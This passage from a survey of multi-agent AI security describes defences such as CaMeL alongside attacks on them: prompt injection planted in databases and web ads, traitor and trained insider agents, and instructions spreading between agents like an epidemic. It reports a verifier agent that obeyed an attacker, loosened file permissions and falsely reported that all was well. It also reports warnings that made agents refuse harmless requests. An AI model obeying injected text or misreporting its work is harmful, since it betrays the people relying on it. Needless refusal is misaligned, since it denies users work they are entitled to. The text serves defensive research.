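The separation provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a step. A supplier's page therefore couldn't make the quotes agent email the company's budget to a stranger if the plan contained no such step. The page could still give a false price, because the reader's task in the plan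 is to find a price.

Sources disagree about how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL performs comparably to an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *SecureClaw (2026)* reports a much larger loss. In its test of the released CaMeL code, run through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

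How well CaMeL works probably depends a lot on its set-up. Its planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output before it worked reasonably well. Some tasks remain difficult even then, because CaMeL, unlike an ordinary agent, can't change its plan after reading something unexpected.

### What CaMeL's successors add

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. Instructions that an attacker had planted in the database did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the notification agent treated the coordinator's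 message as a trusted request, so its planner read the attacker's text and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source can lose control-flow integrity if the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's output in a request to another agent.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves between agents. In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The proof covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one other agent, so it doesn't apply to groups in which all the agents message one another, as the purchasing agents do.

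Even for one agent, CaMeL's tracking has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a program can leak a secret through a step it doesn't take. Suppose a public marker starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the marker unchanged, so CaMeL doesn't label it secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low.

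Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that closes such gaps. A computer-checked proof shows, roughly, that changing a secret can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof guarantees that the rules hold, but not that they forbid every harmful action. In banking tests, attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

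Labels can also leave an agent unable to do its job. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each label consists of a set of permitted readers R and a trust level t. Combining two pieces of information gives the label (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), which keeps only the readers allowed to see both and the lower trust level. Once a purchasing agent has read the confidential budget and a suspicious web page, it can't send what it knows to a supplier or take any action that requires trusted data, and nothing it reads later can restore those permissions.

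APPA lets a disposable copy of the agent read the page so that the original can keep its permissions. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed list, such as "in stock" or "out of stock", though a malicious page can still make it choose the wrong one. An approver can also authorise one exact action without loosening the rules for the next. Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and the system scored between 64.2% and 91% for usefulness. This result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.2% for the same mix of attacks. It gives less assurance about attackers who study the defence and adapt.

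CaMeL checks each tool call just before running it, so it may run most of a long plan before finding that the last step breaks a rule. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it. It converts the plan into a map of possible states and searches every path for violations of rules such as "no payment before approval". It can also check liveness rules, such as "every open ticket eventually closes", which CaMeL has no natural way to express. If a plan fails, the planner receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it assumes that loops can run any number of times.

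Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need far more complicated plans. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The extra branches also give attackers more opportunities. In one test, a disguised advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's website through a branch the planner had written for dismissing cookie notices.

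### Signed permission between companies

When agents belong to different companies, no single interpreter can monitor them all, so the companies need a common way to prove what each agent may do. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks to other organisations' agents. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A version 1.0 requires the receiving server to check the caller's authority on every operation, before any lookup that might reveal whether a task exists.

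In A2A, agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol (Red Hat, 2025), and each implementer decides what an authenticated agent may do (*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*). If a company gives its quotes agent a credential that also allows it to place orders, the server can apply A2A's checks correctly and still accept a fraudulent order.

An agent can also publish a signed card describing its abilities and how to connect to it. The signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is safe. The operator has to decide whose signatures to trust.

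Payment protocols go further by requiring the permission itself to be signed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. An open mandate sets out the user's constraints before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed mandate covers a specific purchase. PayPal's description of an earlier version gives budgets, product categories and timing as examples of constraints. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires a checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signed version of the whole checkout. The user's side therefore signs the same terms as the merchant, and neither can change them afterwards without invalidating a signature.

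Suppose the purchasing company signs a mandate to buy twenty office chairs for at most $3,000 in total. Under AP2, the merchant verifies that the agent may buy these items, and the payment processor verifies that the payment credential is authorised for this checkout. The processor's check matters more here, because the merchant may be the dishonest supplier that hijacked the agent. Even if both checks work, the supplier can still sell the company twenty bad chairs for $3,000.

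AP2 also relies on a trusted screen where the user gives informed consent before signing. An attacker who controls that screen could obtain a genuine signature on a purchase the user never meant to make.

### Broad grants and late revocation

People tend to grant too much authority, because a permission that is too narrow stops work immediately, while one that is too broad causes no trouble until an attack. If the purchasing company raises its daily payment cap from $10,000 to $50,000 for a busy week and forgets to lower it, an attacker who controls the orders and payments agents could take $350,000 in a week instead of $70,000.

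Asking a person to approve each unusual action helps only while they pay attention. Willison warns that people who get constant requests may start agreeing to everything. He also admits that, after two decades of work on application security, he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's cloud permissions system.

Cancelling a token stops further damage only where somebody checks for cancellations. Suppose the company discovers after two days that an attacker has stolen the payments agent's token. The bank checks its records before every payment, so it can refuse the next one. But if a supplier accepts signed order tokens without contacting the company, a stolen one keeps working there until it expires, up to five days later.

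The company could instead give its agents tokens for a forwarding service that holds the real permission. Switching off the service would cut off every agent that depends on it, including any that received a narrower token from another agent. But no agent could order anything while the service was down, and an attacker who took over the service would have all the permissions it holds.

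## Experiments on group decisions by language-model agents with traitors among them

The agreement proofs assume that honest agents follow a fixed protocol exactly. A language-model agent usually gets a goal and some instructions, and decides for itself what to send and when to change its position. Researchers have no theorem for how a group of such agents will behave, so they have measured it, mostly in simple games where the right outcome is easy to recognise.

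### Groups that fail without a traitor

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent starts with a random number but has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, it sends all the others a proposal and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid agreement if all the honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

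Only 41.6% of 600 runs without traitors ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Every agent saw the same proposals, so a rule such as "adopt the lowest number" would have produced agreement in one round, but the agents had no such rule.

The models' small size partly explains why they often failed to reach valid agreement. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) reached it in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

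When the larger model was told that there might be traitors, it succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% without the warning, and took about twice as long. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning traitors hurts performance. But in the version they describe as leaving traitors out, the agents are told that everyone is honest, so some of the gap may come from that reassurance.

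El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game called the Stag Hunt. Four agents each send a one-word message and then choose to cooperate or play safe. If all four cooperate, each gets 10 points. An agent that plays safe always gets 3, and one that cooperates while another plays safe gets nothing. When the agents knew that they could see only their two neighbours' messages, all four cooperated in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling them, all four cooperated in every round.

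That comparison changes two things at once, because the unannounced version also left out the number of players. Even with no messages hidden, cooperation was 70% under the first set of instructions and 100% under the second. Still, the drop from 70% to 5% is too large to attribute to the number of players, which the agents knew in both cases. Telling agents about a danger can evidently reduce a group's cooperation more than the missing information does.

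Stronger models have trouble as well. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. When every agent ran on GPT-5.4 and kept a separate memory for each conversation, success fell from 50% with one assistant to 20% with seven. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, every run with more than one assistant failed. That agent tended to ask everyone for their free times, but while writing to one assistant it couldn't see what the others had told it. Giving it a single memory for all its conversations raised its success with seven assistants from 0% to 90%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but such a large jump suggests that the software around the model caused more of the failures than the model itself.

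### What one traitor can do

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to groups of eight honest agents, all running on the larger Qwen3 model. The traitors had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't equivocate. Even so, a single traitor made valid agreement collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number, so the attack damaged liveness but left safety largely intact.

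The stopping rule may have made stalling easier. With four traitors there are twelve agents, so it takes eight votes to stop the game. If the traitors never vote to stop, all eight honest agents have to do so in the same round.

In the Stag Hunt, one traitor that promises to cooperate and never does makes full cooperation impossible. El Mir and colleagues focused on how the other agents react. Nearly all of the honest agents cooperated in the first round, and 43% still did in the second, after seeing the betrayal. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually stopped cooperating permanently, while Qwen and Llama models mostly kept trying. In the main experiment, models that kept trying earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that stopped.

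Chugh and colleagues tested whether a traitor could stop a group of agents from scheduling a meeting. They replaced one assistant's agent with one that answered promptly but always had an excuse. In a group chat with five assistants, where GPT-5.4 ran every agent, the share of runs that ended with a booked meeting fell from 60% to 10%. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the professor's agent, the share fell from 80% to 50%. As the professor's agent, GPT-5.4 often booked a time and then cancelled it when the traitor objected, while Opus often waited for the professor to decide.

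The agents had been given no quorum for the meeting and no rule about who could postpone it. Requiring unanimous consent gives each member a veto, and using a better model doesn't remove it.

In *IBGP*, Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025) study what agents can achieve when only some of them have to act together. Suppose that lifting a crate takes three robots, and one or two would drop it. Either at least three honest robots must lift, or none may. In each round, every willing robot announces that it is still willing, and it stays willing only if it counts at least three announcements plus one for each possible traitor. In the last round, three announcements are enough.

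A traitor can split the honest robots by announcing to some and not to others. If that leaves fewer than three willing, they all give up in the next round, so the split does harm only in the last round. A shared random source picks the last round without revealing it beforehand. If twenty rounds are equally likely to be the last, the attack works at most 5% of the time. Mao and colleagues say their protocol tolerates up to half of the agents being malicious, compared with a third for full agreement.

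### Filtering what the models see

A designer can also let the agents choose freely but control what they read. Anand and Pappas put fifteen honest agents in a number game like Berdoz and colleagues' and added traitors, some pushing for high numbers and others for low ones. In a fully linked group, that many honest agents can in theory cope with up to seven traitors. In the experiment, the agents, which ran on a very small model with 3 billion parameters, failed well before that. With six traitors they never agreed in ten trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

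The researchers then applied the trimming rule, with software removing the highest and lowest of the other agents' proposals before each agent saw them. They tried three settings of the model's randomness. Groups with two or four traitors agreed in 0% to 80% of trials without the rule and in 90% to 100% with it.

Much of the coordination seems to come from the filter itself. With no traitors, removing six numbers from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%, presumably because every agent then saw almost the same few middle values.

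The filter kept working even with more than seven traitors, where theory offers no guarantee. Beyond such a bound, some attack will succeed, but not every attack will, and these traitors pushed towards the extremes, which trimming removes. Anand and Pappas warn that a traitor reporting a value within the honest range could evade the filter. Such a traitor is harmless in the classical proof because the proof also fixes how each agent combines the numbers it keeps. Here the language model determines how they are combined, so the guarantee no longer applies.

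### Agreeing on a value and finding the truth

So far, any number or meeting time would do as long as everyone accepted it. Most real decisions also have to be right.

Suppose the purchasing company normally orders ten chairs. Each of the four agents has heard about a different new employee who needs two chairs, so each proposes twelve. They agree at once on twelve, but the company needs eighteen. Trimming can't help, because it keeps the result within the range of the starting proposals. To reach eighteen, the agents have to exchange the facts behind their numbers.

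Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models but no traitors. Four agents, each holding one private fact, had to estimate how many workers a company needed in three roles. The group's decision was the median of their final estimates. The decision was within one worker of the right answer for every role in 92% of runs when agents could explain their estimates, but in only 3% when they could exchange only numbers.

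In a harder version with six agents, two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another contract had been cancelled. With explanations, the median was right in 68% of runs, but the agents ended in agreement in only 42%. In 30% of runs, the median was right but the agents still disagreed. With numbers alone, 15% of runs ended in agreement on a wrong answer. Nobody had asked the agents to agree, so some of the disagreement is unsurprising. Disagreement also varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 groups were both right and in agreement in all 40 runs with explanations, while GPT-5.6 Sol groups achieved this in only five.

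This result is awkward for designers facing traitors, because bare numbers are easy to filter but leave out facts that honest agents need. Explanations include those facts but also let a traitor invent others. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, an agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. GPT-5.4 agents acted on the claim in every run. Groups that included Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 20% to 30% of runs, but the researchers had refined the attack only against GPT-5.4. Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated as many as 10,000 agents and found that, for four of the eight models tested, populations confidently adopted false claims.

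### A vote weighted by confidence

Some questions, such as sums, have answers that an agent can work out or check by itself. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, use such questions to test a voting method called CP-WBFT:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version the model states its own score. In the other, a separate classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity.
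2. Each agent switches to a neighbour's answer if that neighbour's score is higher than its own.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average score. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

If two agents answer "1" with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and a third answers "2" with a score of 0.8, then "2" wins, because the average score for "1" is only 0.5.

Zheng and colleagues report that the method works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. With the classifier and a fully linked group, all seven agents ended with the right answer on every question, both in arithmetic and in judging whether requests were safe. With stated scores, final accuracy was 90% in arithmetic and 30% on the safety questions. By the 3f+1 rule, seven agents can tolerate only two traitors, so the main result appears to refute the theory.

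Agreeing on the answer to an arithmetic problem is a different task from the Byzantine generals problem, in which a lieutenant can't work out which order his commander gave and has to rely on what the others tell him. An agent that can do arithmetic doesn't need the others. If every honest agent solves the sum and ignores its messages, they all agree on the right answer, however many traitors there are.

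The six Byzantine agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o mini, rather than traitors in the usual sense. In the arithmetic test with stated scores, 70% of the answers were right before the agents exchanged anything. The one honest agent in seven can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the Byzantine agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. The researchers also used only ten questions per task, which they picked because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong.

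A real attacker would lie about its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested the version that uses agents' stated confidence scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, with one traitor among seven agents. The traitor gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. In a fully linked group, average accuracy fell from 62% to zero. The method was claimed to tolerate six faulty agents, but it failed here with one, which is well within the classical limit.

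The classifier would be harder to fool, but it has to read the internal activity of every agent, including the compromised ones. A company can't do that with somebody else's agent, and an attacker who controls an agent's machine could send false readings.

### Letting each agent do its own marking

The same paper proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores what senders say about themselves. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. It then repeats these steps, six times in the experiments:

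1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own language model to score every answer it receives between 0 and 1.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the worst, up to a limit of F.
4. It rewrites its answer after reading the rest, and scores the new version.

This adapts the trimming rule from numbers to text. The original rule trims both ends because a false number can be too high or too low, but a poor answer can only score too low. The communication graph therefore only needs to be (F+1)-robust instead of (2F+1)-robust. If a reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent.

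However, that guarantee applies only to scores, so a wrong answer will pass if the scoring model rates it highly. The paper warns that an overconfident agent may give correct neighbours low scores and stay wrong. SAC also requires seven agents to make 91 calls to a language model to answer one question, compared with seven calls if they work alone.

The table gives results for fully linked groups of seven agents, four of them strong. In the first four tests, the other three are two weaker but honest agents and one traitor. In the last test, all three are traitors. The two right-hand columns show how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer.

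| Test | Strong model | Strong agents' accuracy before talking | Confidence-weighted vote | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC protects a group much better than a vote that trusts stated confidence. But the strong agents often had little to gain from the group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in the HMMT competition alone, and talking to traitors lowered its accuracy even with the filter. The weaker agents benefited more, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. For questions that one good model can answer, a company might do better to pay for that model and skip the discussion.

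### An attacker that practises

Most of the traitors in these experiments follow simple instructions. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker against a simulation of the group it would join. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o then had ten rounds to gather at the same point on a line. They succeeded in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with an attacker that was only told to disrupt them, and 83% with the trained attacker.

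The last two figures each come from 500 runs, so chance could easily produce a three-point gap between them. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary. So far they have shown that an insider does harm, but not that training made it more dangerous.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, settles that question for the models it tested. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. In the gathering game, agreement fell from 46% without an attacker to 32% with an instructed attacker and 14% with a trained one. In larger groups with a trained attacker, over 60% of games remained unresolved even after 50 rounds.

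In another experiment, three honest agents and an insider debated difficult multiple-choice questions. The insider argued for a wrong answer, and the honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. Another language model read each debate and tried to name the insider. It succeeded 13% of the time, and it also named an agent in about 20% of debates that had no insider.

Ju and colleagues then tried versions of the earlier defences against the same insider. In the debates, trimming meant ignoring the answer with the least support. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, so the insider couldn't score as confident just by claiming to be certain. A dash marks a combination without a separate result.

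| Defence | Gathering game: agreement, no attack | Gathering game: agreement, trained insider | Debate: accuracy, no attack | Debate: accuracy, trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| Trimming | – | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| Confidence filter | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| SAC | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| Retrained honest agents | – | – | 71% | 69% |

Trimming did best of the three filters but fell far short of the recovery that Anand and Pappas saw. The groups were smaller and the models different, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Within the gathering game, though, agreement under the same trimming rule was 66% against a traitor that picked numbers at random and 23% against the trained insider. A filter that works well against a crude attacker may therefore do little against a skilled one. SAC also made it harder for honest agents to gather when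 nobody was attacking.

Retraining worked far better. Ju and colleagues collected the honest agents' replies under attack and trained the model to prefer those that matched the agent's answers when no insider was present. The retrained agents also did better against an attack from earlier research that wasn't used in their training, with 68% accuracy compared with 43% for ordinary agents.

The main uncertainty is how long the defence would keep working, because nobody gave the insider a chance to practise against the retrained agents. The defence also requires control over the honest agents' models, so a company could retrain its own four purchasing agents but not a supplier's.

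Using a larger model does not by itself solve the problem. Ju and colleagues placed the insider, without further training, in gathering games with six other models. Agreement among agents using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 97% to 53%, while agreement among those using the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 96% to 21%. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, held up best, falling from 94% to 75%. All six models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these results don't show how GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 would fare against an insider trained against them.

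## Experiments on how far one bad agent's influence spreads

In most experiments so far, all the agents did the same job and received messages directly from one another. Companies more often divide the work among agents, as the purchasing team does. The damage from one bad agent then depends on who relies on its output and who checks it.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing multi-agent systems. The systems wrote code, answered trick arithmetic questions, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones. The other agents received no warning about the faulty one.

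Each system has one of three layouts. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat group, the agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchy, several agents work on the same problem and an agent above them decides the answer.

| Layout | Systems | Agent with the last word | Faulty agent | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Tester | Coder | 23.7% |
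| Flat group | Camel, SPP | "User" agent or general assistant | Assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | Judge or critic | Debater or solver | 5.5% |

Without a faulty agent, the groups scored about five points higher than a single agent on average, so one bad member could more than cancel the benefit of having a group.

Hierarchies did best with both language models and both ways of introducing errors, but the exact size of their lead is less certain. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies, without explaining how these fit with the 5.5%. Also, one of the chains and one of the flat groups only wrote code, and performance fell far more on code than on the other tasks (22.6%, against 4.7% for translation). This may have made chains and flat groups look worse.

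The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer honest agents would probably catch more mistakes, but a more capable faulty agent can also do more damage. When the researchers rewrote the faulty agent's instructions, performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5, which sometimes failed to follow its instructions to make mistakes, and by 18.2% with GPT-4o.

### Challengers and inspectors

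Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They either told every agent to challenge the work it received or added an inspector agent that read and corrected every message before passing it on.

In the Self-collaboration chain, a coder with rewritten instructions cut the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenging alone raised it to 70.7, the inspector alone raised it to 74.4, and the two together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. The honest agents ran on the same model as the coder and could often see what was wrong with the code, but they had let the errors through because their instructions covered only their own part of the job.

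Programming suits this kind of checking because a wrong program usually fails some test. Even so, in all six systems, agents could drop a correct objection after reading a code comment that claimed the bug was fixed. The inspector is also a new target, because it can rewrite every message the team sends. An attacker would therefore gain more by compromising the inspector than the coder, but none of the experiments tested a compromised inspector.

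### When the agent at the top is compromised

Huang and colleagues think hierarchies do better because the top agent sees several answers to the same question and can notice when one is wrong. That is plausible, but in their main tests the faulty agent was always one of the agents giving answers, not the top agent. A faulty top agent can ignore the correct answers, however many it receives.

Their closest test of this used Camel and MetaGPT, two systems that aren't hierarchies. Corrupting the agent that hands out the work lowered the score more than corrupting the agent that does it, to 25.3 instead of 29.3 in Camel and to 22.0 instead of 26.8 in MetaGPT. These gaps amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164, so some of the difference may be chance.

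In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They planted a false claim in teams arranged as a star, where a manager exchanges messages with workers who don't write to one another. A claim planted with the manager infected the whole team, while one planted with a worker had an infection rate of 15.9% in teams built with CrewAI and 9.7% in teams built with LangGraph, two popular toolkits. Abedini and colleagues' stubborn attacker was likewise most persuasive at the centre of a star.

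Whether a manager makes a team safer therefore depends on whether the bad agent results from a random fault or an attacker's choice. If the CrewAI rates held for a manager with four workers, a random fault in one of the five agents would infect about a third of the team on average. An attacker who could choose which agent to compromise would pick the manager and infect the whole team.

An honest manager can also waste the advantage of hearing several answers. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which the manager gave one agent a job and asked another to verify it. Only the verifier followed an attacker's instruction. It loosened the permissions on a file and then reported that all was well, and the manager believed it without looking at the file. In a run on a different system, the manager heard from four agents, noticed that two reports conflicted and left the file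 untouched. But none of those four agents had followed the attacker's instruction, so comparing the reports was not the only reason the file stayed safe.

A team of language-model agents could let workers check a manager's decisions, as PBFT lets backups check a new leader's choices. Workers would see one another's answers and could block a decision that contradicts those answers. They would need more links to do this, and false claims could also spread through those links.

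### Spread as an epidemic

As well as bad work, a bad agent can pass on the attacker's instructions. These can compromise the agents that read them, which then pass the instructions on to others.

Researchers first demonstrated this spread in 2024. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes one study, Agent Smith, in which a doctored image in one simulated agent's memory spread through a population as the agents met in pairs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes two other early studies. In one, Prompt Infection, agents passed harmful text directly to one another. In the other, harmful text spread between email assistants that automatically filed incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages.

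The mathematics comes from the study of disease. R is the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. If R is 2, one infected agent leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. R falls as an outbreak grows, because more of the agents that receive the text already have it.

Suppose an infected agent has ten contacts and writes to each of them once a day. Each message has a 10% chance of infecting its reader, and the agent keeps the attacker's text in its memory for four days. Each contact therefore gets four messages and has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of being infected. The agent infects 3.4 of its ten contacts on average, so R is 3.4, and the fifth wave alone would contain over 450 agents if there were that many left to infect. A designer can lower R by limiting how many others each agent may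 write to, how often it may write, and how long it remembers what it has read.

| Limits | Contacts | Messages to each contact | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Four contacts instead of ten | 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| One message to each contact every other day | 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Memory cleared after two days | 10 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Four contacts and memory cleared after two days | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
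| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |

No single limit brings R below 1, but two together do. An outbreak would then reach about four agents on average, counting the first. The limits also make honest agents lose contacts, wait longer for answers and forget useful information.

The result depends heavily on the chance that a message works. If that chance were 40% instead of 10%, R would be 1.6 even with all three limits. Experiments by Wu and colleagues give some reason to worry that the chance could be high. They tested four set-ups on 20 tasks, and agents that started from a normal request did something forbidden in 0% to 5% of runs. When agents were given a harmful job that another model had already begun and were told to continue, they carried it out in 40% to 95% of runs, which was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they were asked for the same harm directly. Safety tests that use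 only direct requests may therefore underestimate how easily agents influence one another. But the researchers wrote the unfinished jobs into the agents' histories themselves, and they did not test whether the agents would pass the harm on.

Cleaning infected agents lowers R too, but it may have to happen very fast. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 21 to 32 for agents with five active contacts each, if people clean 5% of the infected agents in each cycle of messages. By the same formula, cleaning half of them in each cycle would still leave R at about 1.6 to 2.4. Between 36% and 58% of agents would then be infected at any time, because cleaned agents can catch the infection again. Nobody has observed such an outbreak. These figures are calculated from measured attack success rates and assume that all agents have the same number of contacts.

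### What the communication graph adds

An average hides the difference between a manager that writes to everyone and a worker that writes only to the manager. Xie and colleagues replace the number of contacts with ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who hears whom. It works as an effective number of contacts for the whole graph. If β is the chance that a false claim passes along one link in one step, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in that step, the claim spreads at first when

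βρ > δ

For the four purchasing agents, ρ is 3 if every agent hears every other, and about 1.7 if one agent sits at the centre and the rest communicate only with it. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, a false claim would spread in the fully linked team, where βρ is 0.9 and exceeds δ, but die out in the star, where βρ is about 0.52.

The agents that Xie and colleagues measured were far worse than that at dropping false claims. In the fitted model, the chance of passing a claim along a link ranged from 37% to 92%, depending on the layout, while the chance of dropping it was never above 2.5%. Because agents so rarely drop a false claim, removing links can slow its spread but is unlikely to stop it. In five of six toolkits, every agent eventually repeated or relied on the planted error, including in some teams that had a reviewer.

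The threshold can also mislead in small teams. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero because no message returns to an agent that sent it. The formula correctly predicts that the claim can't keep growing, but the claim may still reach every agent before it stops spreading. Xie and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide to early growth and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction.

A designer may not know the whole graph of connections between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant worked for a different person and remembered things between tasks. The assistants never wrote to one another, but the people exchanged reports and other files. An assistant that read an infected file could later put the attacker's instructions into a file it wrote for somebody else. In the larger simulated workplaces and households, the instructions reached 60% to 80% of the assistants,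 even with the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps.

The version of the attack in the main tests relied on assistants being able to contact the attacker's server. Blocking such connections would leave a weaker attack, because assistants shorten and paraphrase what they remember and gradually lose parts of the instructions.

Agents can also be linked by accident. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing many agents in parallel, each in its own container, a sealed-off space on a shared computer. With one package's default settings, a program in one container could read data from another over a shared internal network. Cutting the container's network connection stopped this.

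### The price of suspicion

Making agents more suspicious can help prevent infection in the first place, but it may also lead them to refuse honest requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Seven agents with different jobs, such as reading the literature or running the laboratory robot, worked together under a manager called Atlas. Soon after the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. The instruction often passed through several agents before reaching one that could act on it, and they usually reworded it along the way.

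The researchers tried four defences. Two added a warning to every agent's instructions, and two, which they call vaccines, gave every agent a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each type had an "active" version, meant to make agents alert their colleagues as well. The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by how often agents accepted odd but harmless requests.

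| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented explosions but made agents much less cooperative. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but the share of odd requests that agents accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the ordinary warning and to 17% with the active one. GPT-3.5, however, became less safe with warnings. The active vaccine had the best average and did not measurably reduce cooperation, although its lead over the warnings is small enough to be due to chance.

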